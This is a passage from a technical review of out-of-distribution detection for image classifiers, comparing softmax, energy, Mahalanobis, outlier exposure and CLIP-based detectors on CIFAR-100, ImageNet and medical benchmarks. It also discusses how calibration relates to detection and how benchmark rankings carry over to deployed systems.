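Zhang and colleagues compared these methods under the same rules. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times, for 100 epochs each, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell along a cosine curve. The post-hoc scores all use the same ordinary networks, which classify 77.25% of the test images correctly. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the AUROC, in per cent, over the three runs.

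| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 77.76 ± 0.44 |
| ODIN | 79.90 ± 0.11 | 79.28 ± 0.21 |
| Energy | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 79.77 ± 0.61 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.69 ± 0.09 | 69.39 ± 1.39 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.15 ± 0.11 | 82.92 ± 0.42 |
| Outlier exposure | 88.30 ± 0.10 | 81.41 ± 1.49 |

Most of these gaps are larger than chance would produce. Energy beats softmax by 2.01 points on the far sets. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference is √((0.44² + 0.61²) / 3) = 0.43 points, so the lead is more than four standard errors. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but both scores use the same three networks, which should make the comparison more precise. Energy's lead on the near sets is only 0.64 points, but the scores there vary so little that this lead is just as unlikely to be due to chance.

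Other differences are too small to be meaningful. Relative Mahalanobis is 0.12 points behind softmax on the near sets, about one standard error. On the far sets it is 1.51 points ahead of outlier exposure, but outlier exposure varies so much between runs that the standard error is 0.89. Logit normalisation also varies between runs, and its far-OOD AUROC of 81.53 ± 1.26 is well above softmax's but indistinguishable from outlier exposure's.

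The subtraction in relative Mahalanobis distance improves detection by 21 points on the near out-of-distribution sets. Plain Mahalanobis distance scores about 21 points below softmax on those sets, even though it uses more information about the image.

### Why the far sets are harder for softmax

For softmax, ODIN and energy, the far-OOD average is lower than the near-OOD average. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the terms "near" and "far", and the reason can't be determined from the averages alone.

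Park and colleagues list the AUROC on each unfamiliar dataset, and *RankOOD* (2025) does the same for outlier exposure:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (near) | Tiny ImageNet (near) | MNIST (far) | SVHN (far) | Textures (far) | Places365 (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.47 | 82.07 | 76.08 | 78.42 | 77.32 | 79.22 |
| ODIN | 78.18 | 81.63 | 83.79 | 74.54 | 79.33 | 79.45 |
| Maximum logit | 79.21 | 82.90 | 78.91 | 81.65 | 78.39 | 79.75 |
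| Energy | 79.05 | 82.76 | 79.18 | 82.03 | 78.35 | 79.52 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.87 | 61.50 | 67.47 | 70.68 | 76.26 | 63.15 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.75 | 82.55 | 79.74 | 84.89 | 83.65 | 83.40 |
| Nearest neighbour | 77.02 | 83.34 | 82.36 | 84.15 | 83.66 | 79.43 |
| Outlier exposure | 76.70 | 99.89 | 80.68 | 84.37 | 82.18 | 78.39 |

Much of the reversal comes from Tiny ImageNet, which is the easiest of the six sets for softmax and energy. If CIFAR-10 were the only near set, the reversal would shrink from 2.5 points to 0.7 for softmax and disappear for energy, whose far average of 79.77 is higher than its 79.05 on CIFAR-10.

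Tiny ImageNet is easier to detect than CIFAR-10 for every method in the table, probably because its photographs come from a different source and were shrunk differently, whereas CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share both source and processing. Class overlap can't be the reason, because it would make Tiny ImageNet harder for a detector that goes by class.

The rest of the reversal comes from softmax doing badly on digits and textures. Handwritten digits look nothing like CIFAR-100, yet softmax has its lowest AUROC on them. Park and colleagues help to explain this with measurements of the trace of the feature Hessian, which is large when a network spreads its probability over many classes. On their CIFAR-100 networks, the trace averaged 0.546 for familiar images, 1.394 for near-OOD images and 1.262 for far-OOD images. So, on average, the networks spread their probability less widely for digits, house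 numbers, textures and scenes than for unfamiliar objects. Of the six OOD sets, MNIST had the lowest trace and Tiny ImageNet the highest, and these are also the sets on which softmax has its lowest and highest AUROC.

A network can be confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. *No True State-of-the-Art?* illustrates this with a toy example of points on a plane. One familiar class sits around (−10, −10) and the other around (−2, −2), so a straight boundary runs between them near (−6, −6). The unfamiliar points sit around (6.5, 6.5). They are on the second class's side of the boundary and much farther from the boundary than any familiar point, so the classifier is more confident about them than about anything it trained on. The AUROC is 0% for softmax and 100% for a simple distance score.

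The distance scores on CIFAR-100 fit this account. Nearest-neighbour distance beats softmax by about six points each on MNIST, SVHN and Textures, but scores a point and a half lower on CIFAR-10. For both nearest-neighbour and relative Mahalanobis distance, the far sets are easier on average than the near ones, as expected from their labels. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a score that combines softmax with distance to the class centres. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, the score improved on softmax for every test set except CIFAR-10.

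The exact size of the reversal is much less certain than its cause. In the same paper, the spread of the softmax AUROC over three networks is 0.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.28 points on MNIST. In *CORE* (2026), another ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 gets 68.0% on MNIST, eight points below the OpenOOD networks.

*CORE* also adds two scene datasets, LSUN and iSUN, to the far group. On OpenOOD's four far sets, its energy score averages 78.3%, compared with about 79.8% on the near sets. Including LSUN and iSUN raises the far average to 80.5%, above the near average. The finding that far-OOD is harder for energy therefore depends on using only OpenOOD's four far sets, two of which contain only digits.

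### What outlier exposure learned

Outlier exposure has the highest near-OOD average in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, eight points above softmax. All of that lead comes from Tiny ImageNet, where it scores 17.8 points above softmax, compared with 1.8 points below softmax on CIFAR-10.

The network's training outliers, the TIN-597 set, come from the same source as Tiny ImageNet but share no classes with it. The AUROC of 99.89% suggests that the network learned the general look of shrunken ImageNet photographs. Because some class overlap may remain in the benchmark, a detector that judged purely by class could reach only about 92%. To score higher, the network would have to reject ImageNet photographs even when they show CIFAR-100 classes, such as buses.

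Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones. MixOE, which also trains on outliers, gets 80.95% on the near sets, no better than the energy score of an ordinary network, so access to TIN-597 doesn't guarantee a high score.

Outlier exposure will probably work very well for someone who knows what kind of unfamiliar image will turn up and can therefore collect examples to train on. Otherwise, the CIFAR-10 column is the better guide, and there an ordinary network with no extra data does better than one trained with outlier exposure.

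### Rankings that change with the unfamiliar set

No method in the per-dataset table is best on every dataset. Maximum logit is best on CIFAR-10, ODIN on MNIST, relative Mahalanobis on SVHN and Places365, and outlier exposure on Tiny ImageNet.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* argued in 2021 that no detection method is best on every dataset. It compared softmax, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, using a ResNet-34 and no unfamiliar images for tuning. Mahalanobis beat softmax on 14 pairs. In the other two, CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset, and the unfamiliar ones were CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have nearly the same classes as each other. Of the five tests of CIFAR-100 networks, only these two used unfamiliar everyday objects without the old resizing artefacts. The Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images were the old resized copies. Mahalanobis did beat softmax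 on everyday objects when CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar one, by 89.7% to 86.7%.

The amount of training data mattered as much as the choice of dataset. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with the full training sets and on only 3 with a tenth of the images. The paper's explanation is that Mahalanobis relies on a covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well.

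The paper's second toy dataset shows that distance can fail as badly as softmax. Its unfamiliar points lie between the two classes, close to the boundary, with a few stray familiar points beside them. Softmax separates them perfectly because confidence is low near the boundary. The distance score gets 32.5%, worse than guessing, because the stray points make the unfamiliar ones look close to the training data. Neither kind of score can be best in general, since how well each works depends on where the unfamiliar images fall.

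Differences in implementation can change the ranking too. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, *No True State-of-the-Art?* reports 88.1% for plain Mahalanobis, well above softmax, while Park and colleagues report 70.68%, well below softmax. The networks and training lengths differed, so it isn't clear what caused the gap. On the same pair, ODIN gets 74.54% in Park and colleagues' table. The 2021 paper reports 81.2% for ODIN with fixed settings and 96.2% after tuning on SVHN images. A table that takes ODIN's score from one paper and another method's score from a different paper could therefore rank them misleadingly.

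### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

*Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need* (Vaze et al., 2022) claims that better accuracy on known classes brings better detection of unknown ones. If so, many specialized detection methods may be unnecessary.

Some link between the two is a matter of arithmetic. Let A be the classifier's accuracy, let *a* be the AUROC using only the familiar images it gets right, and let *b* be the AUROC using only those it gets wrong. Then

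AUROC = A × a + (1 − A) × b.

Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so *b* is normally lower than *a*. If *a* is 86% and *b* is 60%, a network with 77.25% accuracy has an AUROC of 80.1%. Raising its accuracy to 85% would raise the AUROC to 82.1%, even if the network had learned nothing new about unfamiliar images.

Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-200 support the claim, at least for softmax. They trained the same ResNet-18 with ordinary training images and with six kinds of altered images, which produced seven accuracies and seven near-OOD AUROCs:

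| Training images | Accuracy | Softmax | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAugment | 83.41 | 80.99 | 80.65 |
| DeepAugment | 85.00 | 81.39 | 80.61 |
| PixMix | 85.79 | 82.15 | 81.36 |
| Ordinary | 86.37 | 83.34 | 82.38 |
| RandAugment | 86.58 | 83.17 | 81.56 |
| AugMix | 87.01 | 83.49 | 82.87 |
| RegMixup | 87.25 | 84.13 | 79.38 |

The correlation between accuracy and softmax AUROC is 0.95. For ASH, a score that removes weak activations and simplifies the rest, the correlation is 0.22, and the most accurate network has the worst detection results. A gain in accuracy may therefore improve a network's detection with one score and worsen it with another.

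ImageNet-200 is also the closest thing to a standard test for networks trained on classes like Tiny ImageNet's, though its classes are different and its images are larger. Softmax scores 83.34% on the near sets and 90.13% on the far sets. The reversal does not appear here, which was almost inevitable because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet groups by difficulty.

In other experiments, higher accuracy did not always bring better detection. *No True State-of-the-Art?* trained small Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for between 50 and 500 epochs, with three networks at each length. Accuracy kept rising with longer training, but detection of SVHN got worse after 200 epochs. Zhang and colleagues expected vision transformers to be better detectors than ResNet-50 on ImageNet because they were about five points more accurate, but found no noticeable improvement. They suspect that existing detection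 scores suit convolutional networks better.

Accuracy also can't explain why detection scores perform differently on the same network. The post-hoc methods Zhang and colleagues tested have AUROCs from 46% to 81% on the CIFAR-100 near sets, all with an accuracy of 77.25%. The best training method for detection isn't necessarily the most accurate either. G-ODIN, which changes how the network computes its logits, has a far-OOD AUROC of 85.67%, eight points above softmax, but its accuracy is nearly three points lower.

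The claim is most convincing as advice about baselines. If a new method uses a better training recipe, a fair comparison uses the same recipe for the softmax or maximum-logit baseline. Otherwise, some of the new method's lead may come from higher accuracy.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have made clear progress on the far-OOD sets. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports a far-OOD average of 88.65 ± 0.64% with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, nearly six points above relative Mahalanobis. The method's best version reaches 93.00% on Textures and 92.18% on SVHN, but on Places365, whose scenes contain ordinary objects, it gets 81.46%, two points below relative Mahalanobis.

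A method can also have a high average on the far sets while doing worse on the near ones. Park and colleagues' own method, FOLD, scores how sharply the energy function curves around an image's features. One version, which chooses its setting without any unfamiliar images, gets 87.42% on SVHN, a far set, and 70.96% on CIFAR-10, a near one. The first result is nine points above softmax and the second is seven and a half points below it.

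FOLD-R, the version with the best overall average, also limits unusually large activations. It averages 82.22% over all six sets, compared with 82.00% for relative Mahalanobis. The difference is small compared with the usual variation between runs on the far sets.

Detectors trained on CIFAR-100 have made almost no progress at recognizing CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. Park and colleagues compare 13 earlier scores and six versions of their own. The best, maximum logit, reaches 79.21%, which is 0.74 points above plain softmax. Because CIFAR-10 images differ so little from CIFAR-100 images in source and processing, those differences give a detector little help, and the CIFAR-10 column is the first to check in any new paper on CIFAR-100.

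Models pretrained at large scale do better. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP to compare each picture with the names of the known classes and with "negative" texts meant to describe other things. The table shows its results on two unfamiliar datasets alongside those of detectors trained from random weights.

| Detector | What the model learned from | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
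| Softmax | CIFAR-100 | 78.47 | 76.08 |
| Maximum logit | CIFAR-100 | 79.21 | 78.91 |
| FOLD-R | CIFAR-100 | 77.49 | 81.84 |
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-100 and TIN-597 | 76.70 | 80.68 |
| CLIP with negative texts | images with captions | 84.19 | 99.97 |

CLIP detects the digit images almost perfectly, but its lead on CIFAR-10 images is only five points. The lead shrinks to about two points when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 images are the ones to detect. CLIP gets 91.81% on that test, and nearest-neighbour distance on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gets 89.73%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where CLIP was much better than an ordinary classifier on the far sets but the results on the near sets were inconclusive.

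The CLIP result is useful to anyone who wants a working detector, but it isn't evidence that scoring with negative texts works better than maximum logit. CLIP was probably trained on many images of dogs and handwritten digits, and a text such as "a photo of a dog" would name a class that a CIFAR-100 network lacks. Testing the texts would require keeping CLIP fixed and changing only the score.

Methods tested on the smaller networks should also be compared under the same conditions. Softmax, energy and the distance scores in OpenOOD can be compared fairly because they use the same three networks. If a method changes the training, its accuracy should be reported alongside its AUROC, and a method that trains on outliers should be compared with others that used the same outliers. The settings for FOLD-R and several older scores were tuned on held-out Tiny ImageNet classes, so comparisons among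 them are fair, but their results on Tiny ImageNet itself are not independent of that tuning.

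## Whether good calibration goes with good detection

Softmax detection uses a network's confidence as its score, so one might expect better calibration to improve detection. CIFAR-100 has no giraffe class, so a network trained on it has no chance of labeling a giraffe correctly. If the network's confidence matched its chance of being right as closely as softmax allows, its confidence on a giraffe would be 1%, the minimum with 100 classes.

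*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) claims that a calibrated network will give low confidence on unseen inputs. Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, go further and include detection in their definition of "well-calibrated", but they warn that better calibration on familiar images may not improve detection. Tack and colleagues treat the two separately, measuring calibration by ECE and detection by AUROC.

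### Where the argument fails

ECE uses only familiar images, so it places no limit on a network's confidence in anything else. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it places no limit on how far confidence is from accuracy. Here are three invented networks:

| Familiar images | Giraffes | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| half at 90% confidence, half at 60%, and right that often | half at 90%, half at 60% | 0 | 50% |
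| the same | all at 95% | 0 | 0% |
| all at 99%, but right only 60% of the time | all at 95% | 39% | 100% |

The network in the top row is perfectly calibrated but detects giraffes no better than chance. In a random pair of one familiar image and one giraffe, each has the higher confidence a quarter of the time, and they tie half the time. The network in the bottom row is severely overconfident, but a confidence threshold of 97% perfectly separates the familiar images from the giraffes.

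The argument would work if calibration held for familiar and unfamiliar images together. Then 90% of the images given 90% confidence would be classified correctly, so at most 10% could be unfamiliar. But such calibration depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images. If a network gives 1,000 familiar images 90% confidence and gets 900 right, adding 10 unfamiliar images at the same confidence lowers its accuracy to 89%, and adding 100 lowers it to 82%. A researcher would need to know the proportion in advance to calibrate for it.

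### Better calibration, much the same detection

Temperature scaling is a convenient test because it changes a network's confidence without changing its predictions. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report that it raises softmax's AUROC from 80.27% to 80.90% on the near sets and from 77.76% to 78.74% on the far sets. These gains close 3% to 4% of the gap to a perfect score, a far smaller effect than temperature scaling has on ECE.

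*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024), which includes experiments on medical records, also found that temperature scaling improved softmax detection by at most 1%. According to the paper, calibration might help detection, but this is too little evidence to claim that it does.

Training a network to be calibrated doesn't seem to help much either. Huang and colleagues add a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss:

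penalty = √( (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) κ(rᵢ, rⱼ) )

Here rᵢ is the confidence on image i, cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and κ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. If a model classifies ten images at 90% confidence and gets nine right, the differences cᵢ − rᵢ are 0.1 nine times and −0.9 once. These add up to zero, so the group adds no penalty. If the model got only five right, the differences would add up to −4 and the penalty would be positive. The formula includes no unfamiliar images, so there is little reason to expect it to lower confidence on them.

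*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports results for this approach with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar one. The penalty improved calibration but did not help detection. Confidence minimisation, a relative of outlier exposure that trains the network to be unsure about extra unfamiliar images, greatly improved detection. However, as Huang and colleagues describe the method, the extra images come from the same distribution as the images to be detected, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of image.

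These papers measure detection by how much the confidence distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images differ:

detection probability = ½ × (1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The three networks in the table above would score 50%, 100% and 100%. The middle one scores 100% because this measure includes any difference, even when the giraffes have *higher* confidence than the familiar images, which would be a total failure by AUROC.

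### Improving one at the other's expense

Confidence minimisation can damage calibration. Huang and colleagues explain that it can make a network underconfident, particularly on images that are hard to identify as familiar or unfamiliar. They therefore add a selector that rejects images for which it predicts a gap between confidence and accuracy. The combined system had the best results in their comparison, but only by rejecting many images.

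Calibration and out-of-distribution detection can improve together. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) adds a term to the training loss that pulls the network's average confidence on in-distribution examples towards its training accuracy. The paper reports better detection and lower calibration error on both image and text datasets.

There is good evidence on how mixup, label smoothing and focal loss affect a different kind of detection, spotting the network's own mistakes on familiar classes. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained several networks three times with each method. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for separating right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-100.

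| Training | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.00 ± 0.35 | 87.75 ± 0.30 | 86.46 ± 0.31 |
| Mixup | 84.03 ± 0.80 | 87.47 ± 0.43 | 86.26 ± 0.63 |
| Label smoothing | 82.85 ± 0.34 | 86.76 ± 0.19 | 85.32 ± 0.10 |
| Focal loss | 84.22 ± 0.17 | 86.89 ± 0.22 | 85.62 ± 0.30 |

Label smoothing and focal loss lower the score on all three networks by more than chance would explain. Mixup also lowers it on the Wide ResNet and DenseNet, but these drops are within the variation between runs.

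Their CIFAR-10 results include both calibration and mistake detection for the same ResNet-110. Mixup cut the network's ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, but its AUROC for detecting mistakes fell from 90.76% to 86.93%. Focal loss cut the ECE further, to 1.60%, and left the AUROC practically unchanged at 90.70%. So calibration can improve a lot with almost no loss in mistake detection, at least on this network.

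Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that these methods reduce overconfidence mainly by lowering confidence on right answers, which brings it closer to the confidence on wrong ones. They show that mixup and label smoothing improve overall ECE but worsen ECE on correctly classified images. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy on those images is 100% by definition, so anything that lowers confidence on them worsens their ECE. Their plots of overlapping confidence distributions are more convincing.

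AUROC also doesn't account for how many mistakes the network makes, but the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) does. Suppose a network makes five predictions, which from most to least confident are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If a user accepts only the most confident prediction, the error rate is 0%. If they accept the top two, three, four or five, it is 0%, 33%, 25% or 40%, respectively. The AURC is the average of all five error rates, about 20%, and lower is better.

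By AURC, mixup does better than ordinary training on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks that Zhu and colleagues tested. The clearest gain is on ConvMixer, a newer design, where the AURC falls from 7.7% to 7.1%. On the Wide ResNet, mixup ranks mistakes slightly less well but makes fewer of them, and the AURC falls from 5.2% to 5.1%. Someone choosing a classifier might reasonably prefer mixup, despite its lower AUROC.

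Logit normalisation, by contrast, was designed for out-of-distribution detection. In a follow-up paper, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count it among the methods that tend to make mistakes on familiar classes harder to find. They suggest that many detection methods leave networks underconfident about familiar images they classify correctly.

### Familiar classes in altered images

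A blurred image of a camel falls between the usual tests of calibration and out-of-distribution detection. The network can still classify it correctly, but its confidence should drop if the blur makes a mistake more likely.

Joy and colleagues used CIFAR-100-C, the set of corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, to measure whether good calibration goes with good detection. The ECE figures use equal-mass bins, and all figures are in per cent.

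| Network and images | Accuracy | ECE, unscaled | ECE, one temperature | ECE, per-image temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, clean | 80.7 | 5.70 | 3.68 | 2.90 |
| Wide ResNet, corrupted | 51.7 | 18.58 | 12.25 | 12.15 |
| ResNet-50, clean | 77.9 | 9.37 | 3.61 | 3.32 |
| ResNet-50, corrupted | 49.7 | 24.25 | 11.76 | 11.67 |

The single temperature still helps on corrupted images, removing a third of the Wide ResNet's ECE and half of ResNet-50's. But the remaining ECE is more than three times as high as on clean images. Giving each image its own temperature adds almost nothing here. The scaled Wide ResNet ensemble has an ECE of 12.62% on the corrupted images, no better than a single scaled network.

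The networks become less confident on corrupted images, but their accuracy falls further. If the scaled Wide ResNet is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence falls by 20 points, from about 84% on clean images to 64% on corrupted ones, while its accuracy falls by 29 points.

A small example shows why one temperature can't calibrate a network on both clean and blurred images. Suppose the network has two classes, and its logits differ by 4 on clean images. Its confidence is 98%, but it is right only 88% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 88%. Now suppose blur reduces the difference to 3 and the accuracy to 65%. With the same temperature, the confidence is 82%, which is 17 points too high. A temperature of about 4.8 would correct this, but it would lower confidence on the clean images to about 70%, 18 points too low.

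Zhu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that calibration methods generally did worse when the data shifted. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reports an example on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 1.5% to 0.3% on clean images, a reduction of four fifths, but only from 14.8% to 10.7% on corrupted ones.

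Stronger corruption makes calibration worse. Joy and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network's ECE generally rises with the level of motion blur, with or without scaling. They tested Tiny ImageNet only on clean images, so their results don't show how large the effect would be on Tiny ImageNet-C. But a fixed temperature will fail on any dataset, not just CIFAR, if corruption lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence.

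Rejecting all corrupted images would be wasteful because the networks in the table still label about half of them correctly. A user would want to keep those answers and reject the rest.

### One test for every kind of failure

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* proposes judging confidence in just this way. Its "unknown detection" task is a form of failure detection in which the goal is to accept only the images that the classifier labels correctly.

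The practical reason for this is that a system that asks a person for help when confidence is low has one threshold, and the person needs to see the wrong answers whatever their cause. In their 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues add that most inputs to a working classifier come from known classes, on which mistakes are common. A method that detects unknown classes, such as giraffes, by making the network less reliable on known ones, such as camels, could therefore do more harm than good.

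The CIFAR version of the benchmark trains a ResNet-18 on 40 CIFAR-100 classes and tests it on those classes, the other 60, and house numbers, textures, scenes and noise. The figures below are percentages, and lower AURC and higher AUROC are better.

| Method | Accuracy | AURC, known classes only | AUROC, other CIFAR-100 classes | AUROC, house numbers | AURC, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
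| Softmax | 74.4 | 7.5 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| ODIN | 74.4 | 8.9 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9 | 9.4 | 71.1 | 96.1 | 74.0 |
| Energy training | 68.9 | 16.2 | 65.6 | 93.9 | 76.2 |
| Ensemble of five | 79.5 | 4.7 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 |

(Energy training fine-tunes the network on outliers, unlike the energy score, which needs no training.)

ODIN looks worse in the joint test than it would in an ordinary detection study, because it roughly matches softmax on unfamiliar images but is worse at ranking the network's own mistakes. The ensemble does best overall, partly because of its higher accuracy.

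Outlier exposure's result shows the problem with using a single score. It beats softmax in the last column, although it is less accurate, worse at finding mistakes on known classes and slightly worse on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It makes up for this on images such as house numbers, which are common in the benchmark. Only 4,000 of the benchmark's 33,640 test images come from known classes, and 10,000 are pure noise. If the joint score counts each image once, fewer than one in ten is an image that softmax should accept.

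This mix also explains why the joint scores are so high. Even if softmax ranked every right answer above every wrong one, its AURC would be about 70%, because the curve includes the error rates when all the giraffes, digits and noise are accepted. Random ranking would give about 91%. With no unfamiliar images, softmax would beat outlier exposure by 7.5% to 9.4%. Which method wins therefore depends on the mix, which the benchmark's designers had to choose.

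Separate scores avoid this problem because readers can weight them to suit the images they expect. Unlike a joint score, they also distinguish faults that need different fixes. A network that confuses otters with seals needs to learn those classes better, whereas one that accepts giraffes may need a different detector or another class.

Outlier exposure doesn't always involve a trade-off. On the paper's larger benchmark, which uses full-size photographs from the same 200 classes as Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.2%, lowered the AURC on known classes from 4.2% to 3.4%, and raised the AUROC on similar unfamiliar classes from 77.5% to 79.2%. The network, the training images and the outliers all differed from those in the CIFAR test, so it isn't clear which of them explains the better result.

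Zhu and colleagues propose a training method that aims to improve every kind of confidence estimate at once. It searches for "flat minima", weight settings where small changes have little effect on the network's predictions. They reason that correct predictions that stay the same under such changes have a wide margin over the alternatives, so the network can remain confident in them while becoming less confident in its mistakes. They report better calibration and failure detection, and strong results on standard OOD benchmarks.

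## What the results can say about deployed classifiers

Suppose a wildlife reserve wants its cameras to name the animals they photograph and to flag any species the classifier hasn't learned. An engineer reads that one detector has an AUROC of 81% on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and another has 78%, and installs the one with 81%. That choice relies on four premises:

1. The familiar test images resemble the familiar animals that the cameras will photograph.
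2. The unfamiliar test sets stand for the new things that the cameras will meet.
3. The ranking of detectors on small images and small networks holds for larger ones.
4. AUROC measures what matters to the person who has to act on the flags.

### Familiar classes that look different

A camera in a wildlife reserve may photograph a camel at night, in the rain or through a dirty lens, but the camel still belongs to the same class. Full-spectrum detection tests how a detector copes with such changes by counting altered images of familiar classes as familiar. Zhang and colleagues added altered images to the familiar set on ImageNet-1K, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, and found that most methods lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC.

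Softmax fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and even that figure flatters it, since nearly half of the familiar images in the test were still ordinary ones. The test has 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 altered ones (10,000 corrupted, 30,000 in styles such as drawings, and 10,000 from a newly collected set). If every image counts equally, the AUROC for the altered images alone must be

(0.6079 × 95,000 − 0.7602 × 45,000) / 50,000 ≈ 47%.

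Softmax therefore does slightly worse than chance at distinguishing an altered image of a known class from an image of a new class.

The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.18% to 54.35%, and the same calculation gives about 35% on the altered images. Whether the detector was wrong to flag those images depends on its purpose. The flags are false alarms if it is meant to detect new classes, but the classifier would have mislabelled about two thirds of the altered images anyway. The reserve would need to measure its classifier's accuracy on its own night-time pictures before deciding whether the detector should accept them.

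MOS had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. It sorts the classes into groups and has the network choose a group as well as a class. Training on altered images also helps. SHE scores an image by comparing its features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. Its result rose from 61.21% to 69.66% when the network was trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each photograph, and this was the best full-spectrum near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K.

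*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai et al., 2025) reports a similar test of nine methods that use CLIP, all of which lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points. These smaller losses don't prove that CLIP is more robust, because this test altered the unfamiliar images as well as the familiar ones, which penalizes a detector less for reacting to odd styles. The order of the nine methods barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order). A published AUROC may therefore be too optimistic for altered images even if the published ranking still holds.

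In medicine, a hospital may want the detector to flag altered images of known classes, not just images of new classes. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenMIBOOD* that training data is often too scarce for a medical classifier to cope with a new scanner, so detecting the new scanner can be more useful than trying to generalise to it. They test the detection of such changes separately from the detection of new classes. In one test, the classifier learned to recognise surgical instruments in clear video frames, and the detector had to pick out frames with smoke. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 32%, which means the classifier was usually more confident about the smoky frames than the clear ones.

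### New things in hospitals and in seawater

A CIFAR-100 network's unfamiliar images are other everyday objects, digits, textures and scenes. Gutbrod and colleagues built three benchmarks around the kinds of novelty that a medical system might meet:

- **Cells.** The network sorts small crops from tissue slides into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. The near-OOD images come from other types of cancer, in humans and dogs, and the far-OOD images are cervical and breast cells from unrelated tests.
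- **Instruments.** The network names the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery. Other instruments and other operations supply the near-OOD images, while bowel polyps and eye surgery supply the far ones.
- **Brains.** The network uses MRI scans to tell healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease. The near-OOD scans show strokes or tumours, or come from a CT scanner, and the far-OOD scans show hearts and abdomens.

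They ran 24 post-hoc methods on all three. The table compares the near-OOD AUROCs (%) of eight of these methods with Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Cells | Instruments | Brains | Medical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 81.05 | 56.58 | 40.17 | 49.47 | 48.74 |
| Energy | 80.91 | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 |
| Softmax | 80.27 | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |
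| Nearest neighbour | 80.18 | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.15 | 52.23 | 67.73 | 71.69 | 63.88 |
| ViM | 74.98 | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.69 | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 46.31 | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 |

Across the 17 methods that appear in both benchmarks, those that rank high on CIFAR-100 tend to rank low on the medical sets, with a rank correlation of about −0.57. Maximum logit, the best post-hoc method on the CIFAR-100 near sets, came 23rd of 24 on the medical ones. A hospital that picked its detector from the top of the CIFAR-100 list would probably have done worse than one that picked at random.

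The instrument classifier's logits were misleading on instruments it hadn't been trained on. Its "grasper" predictions had an average confidence of 79% on familiar frames, but 94% on frames of robotic surgery with the new instruments. The features of these instruments lay close to those of the grasper class, which seems to have become the default for anything that didn't clearly belong to another class.

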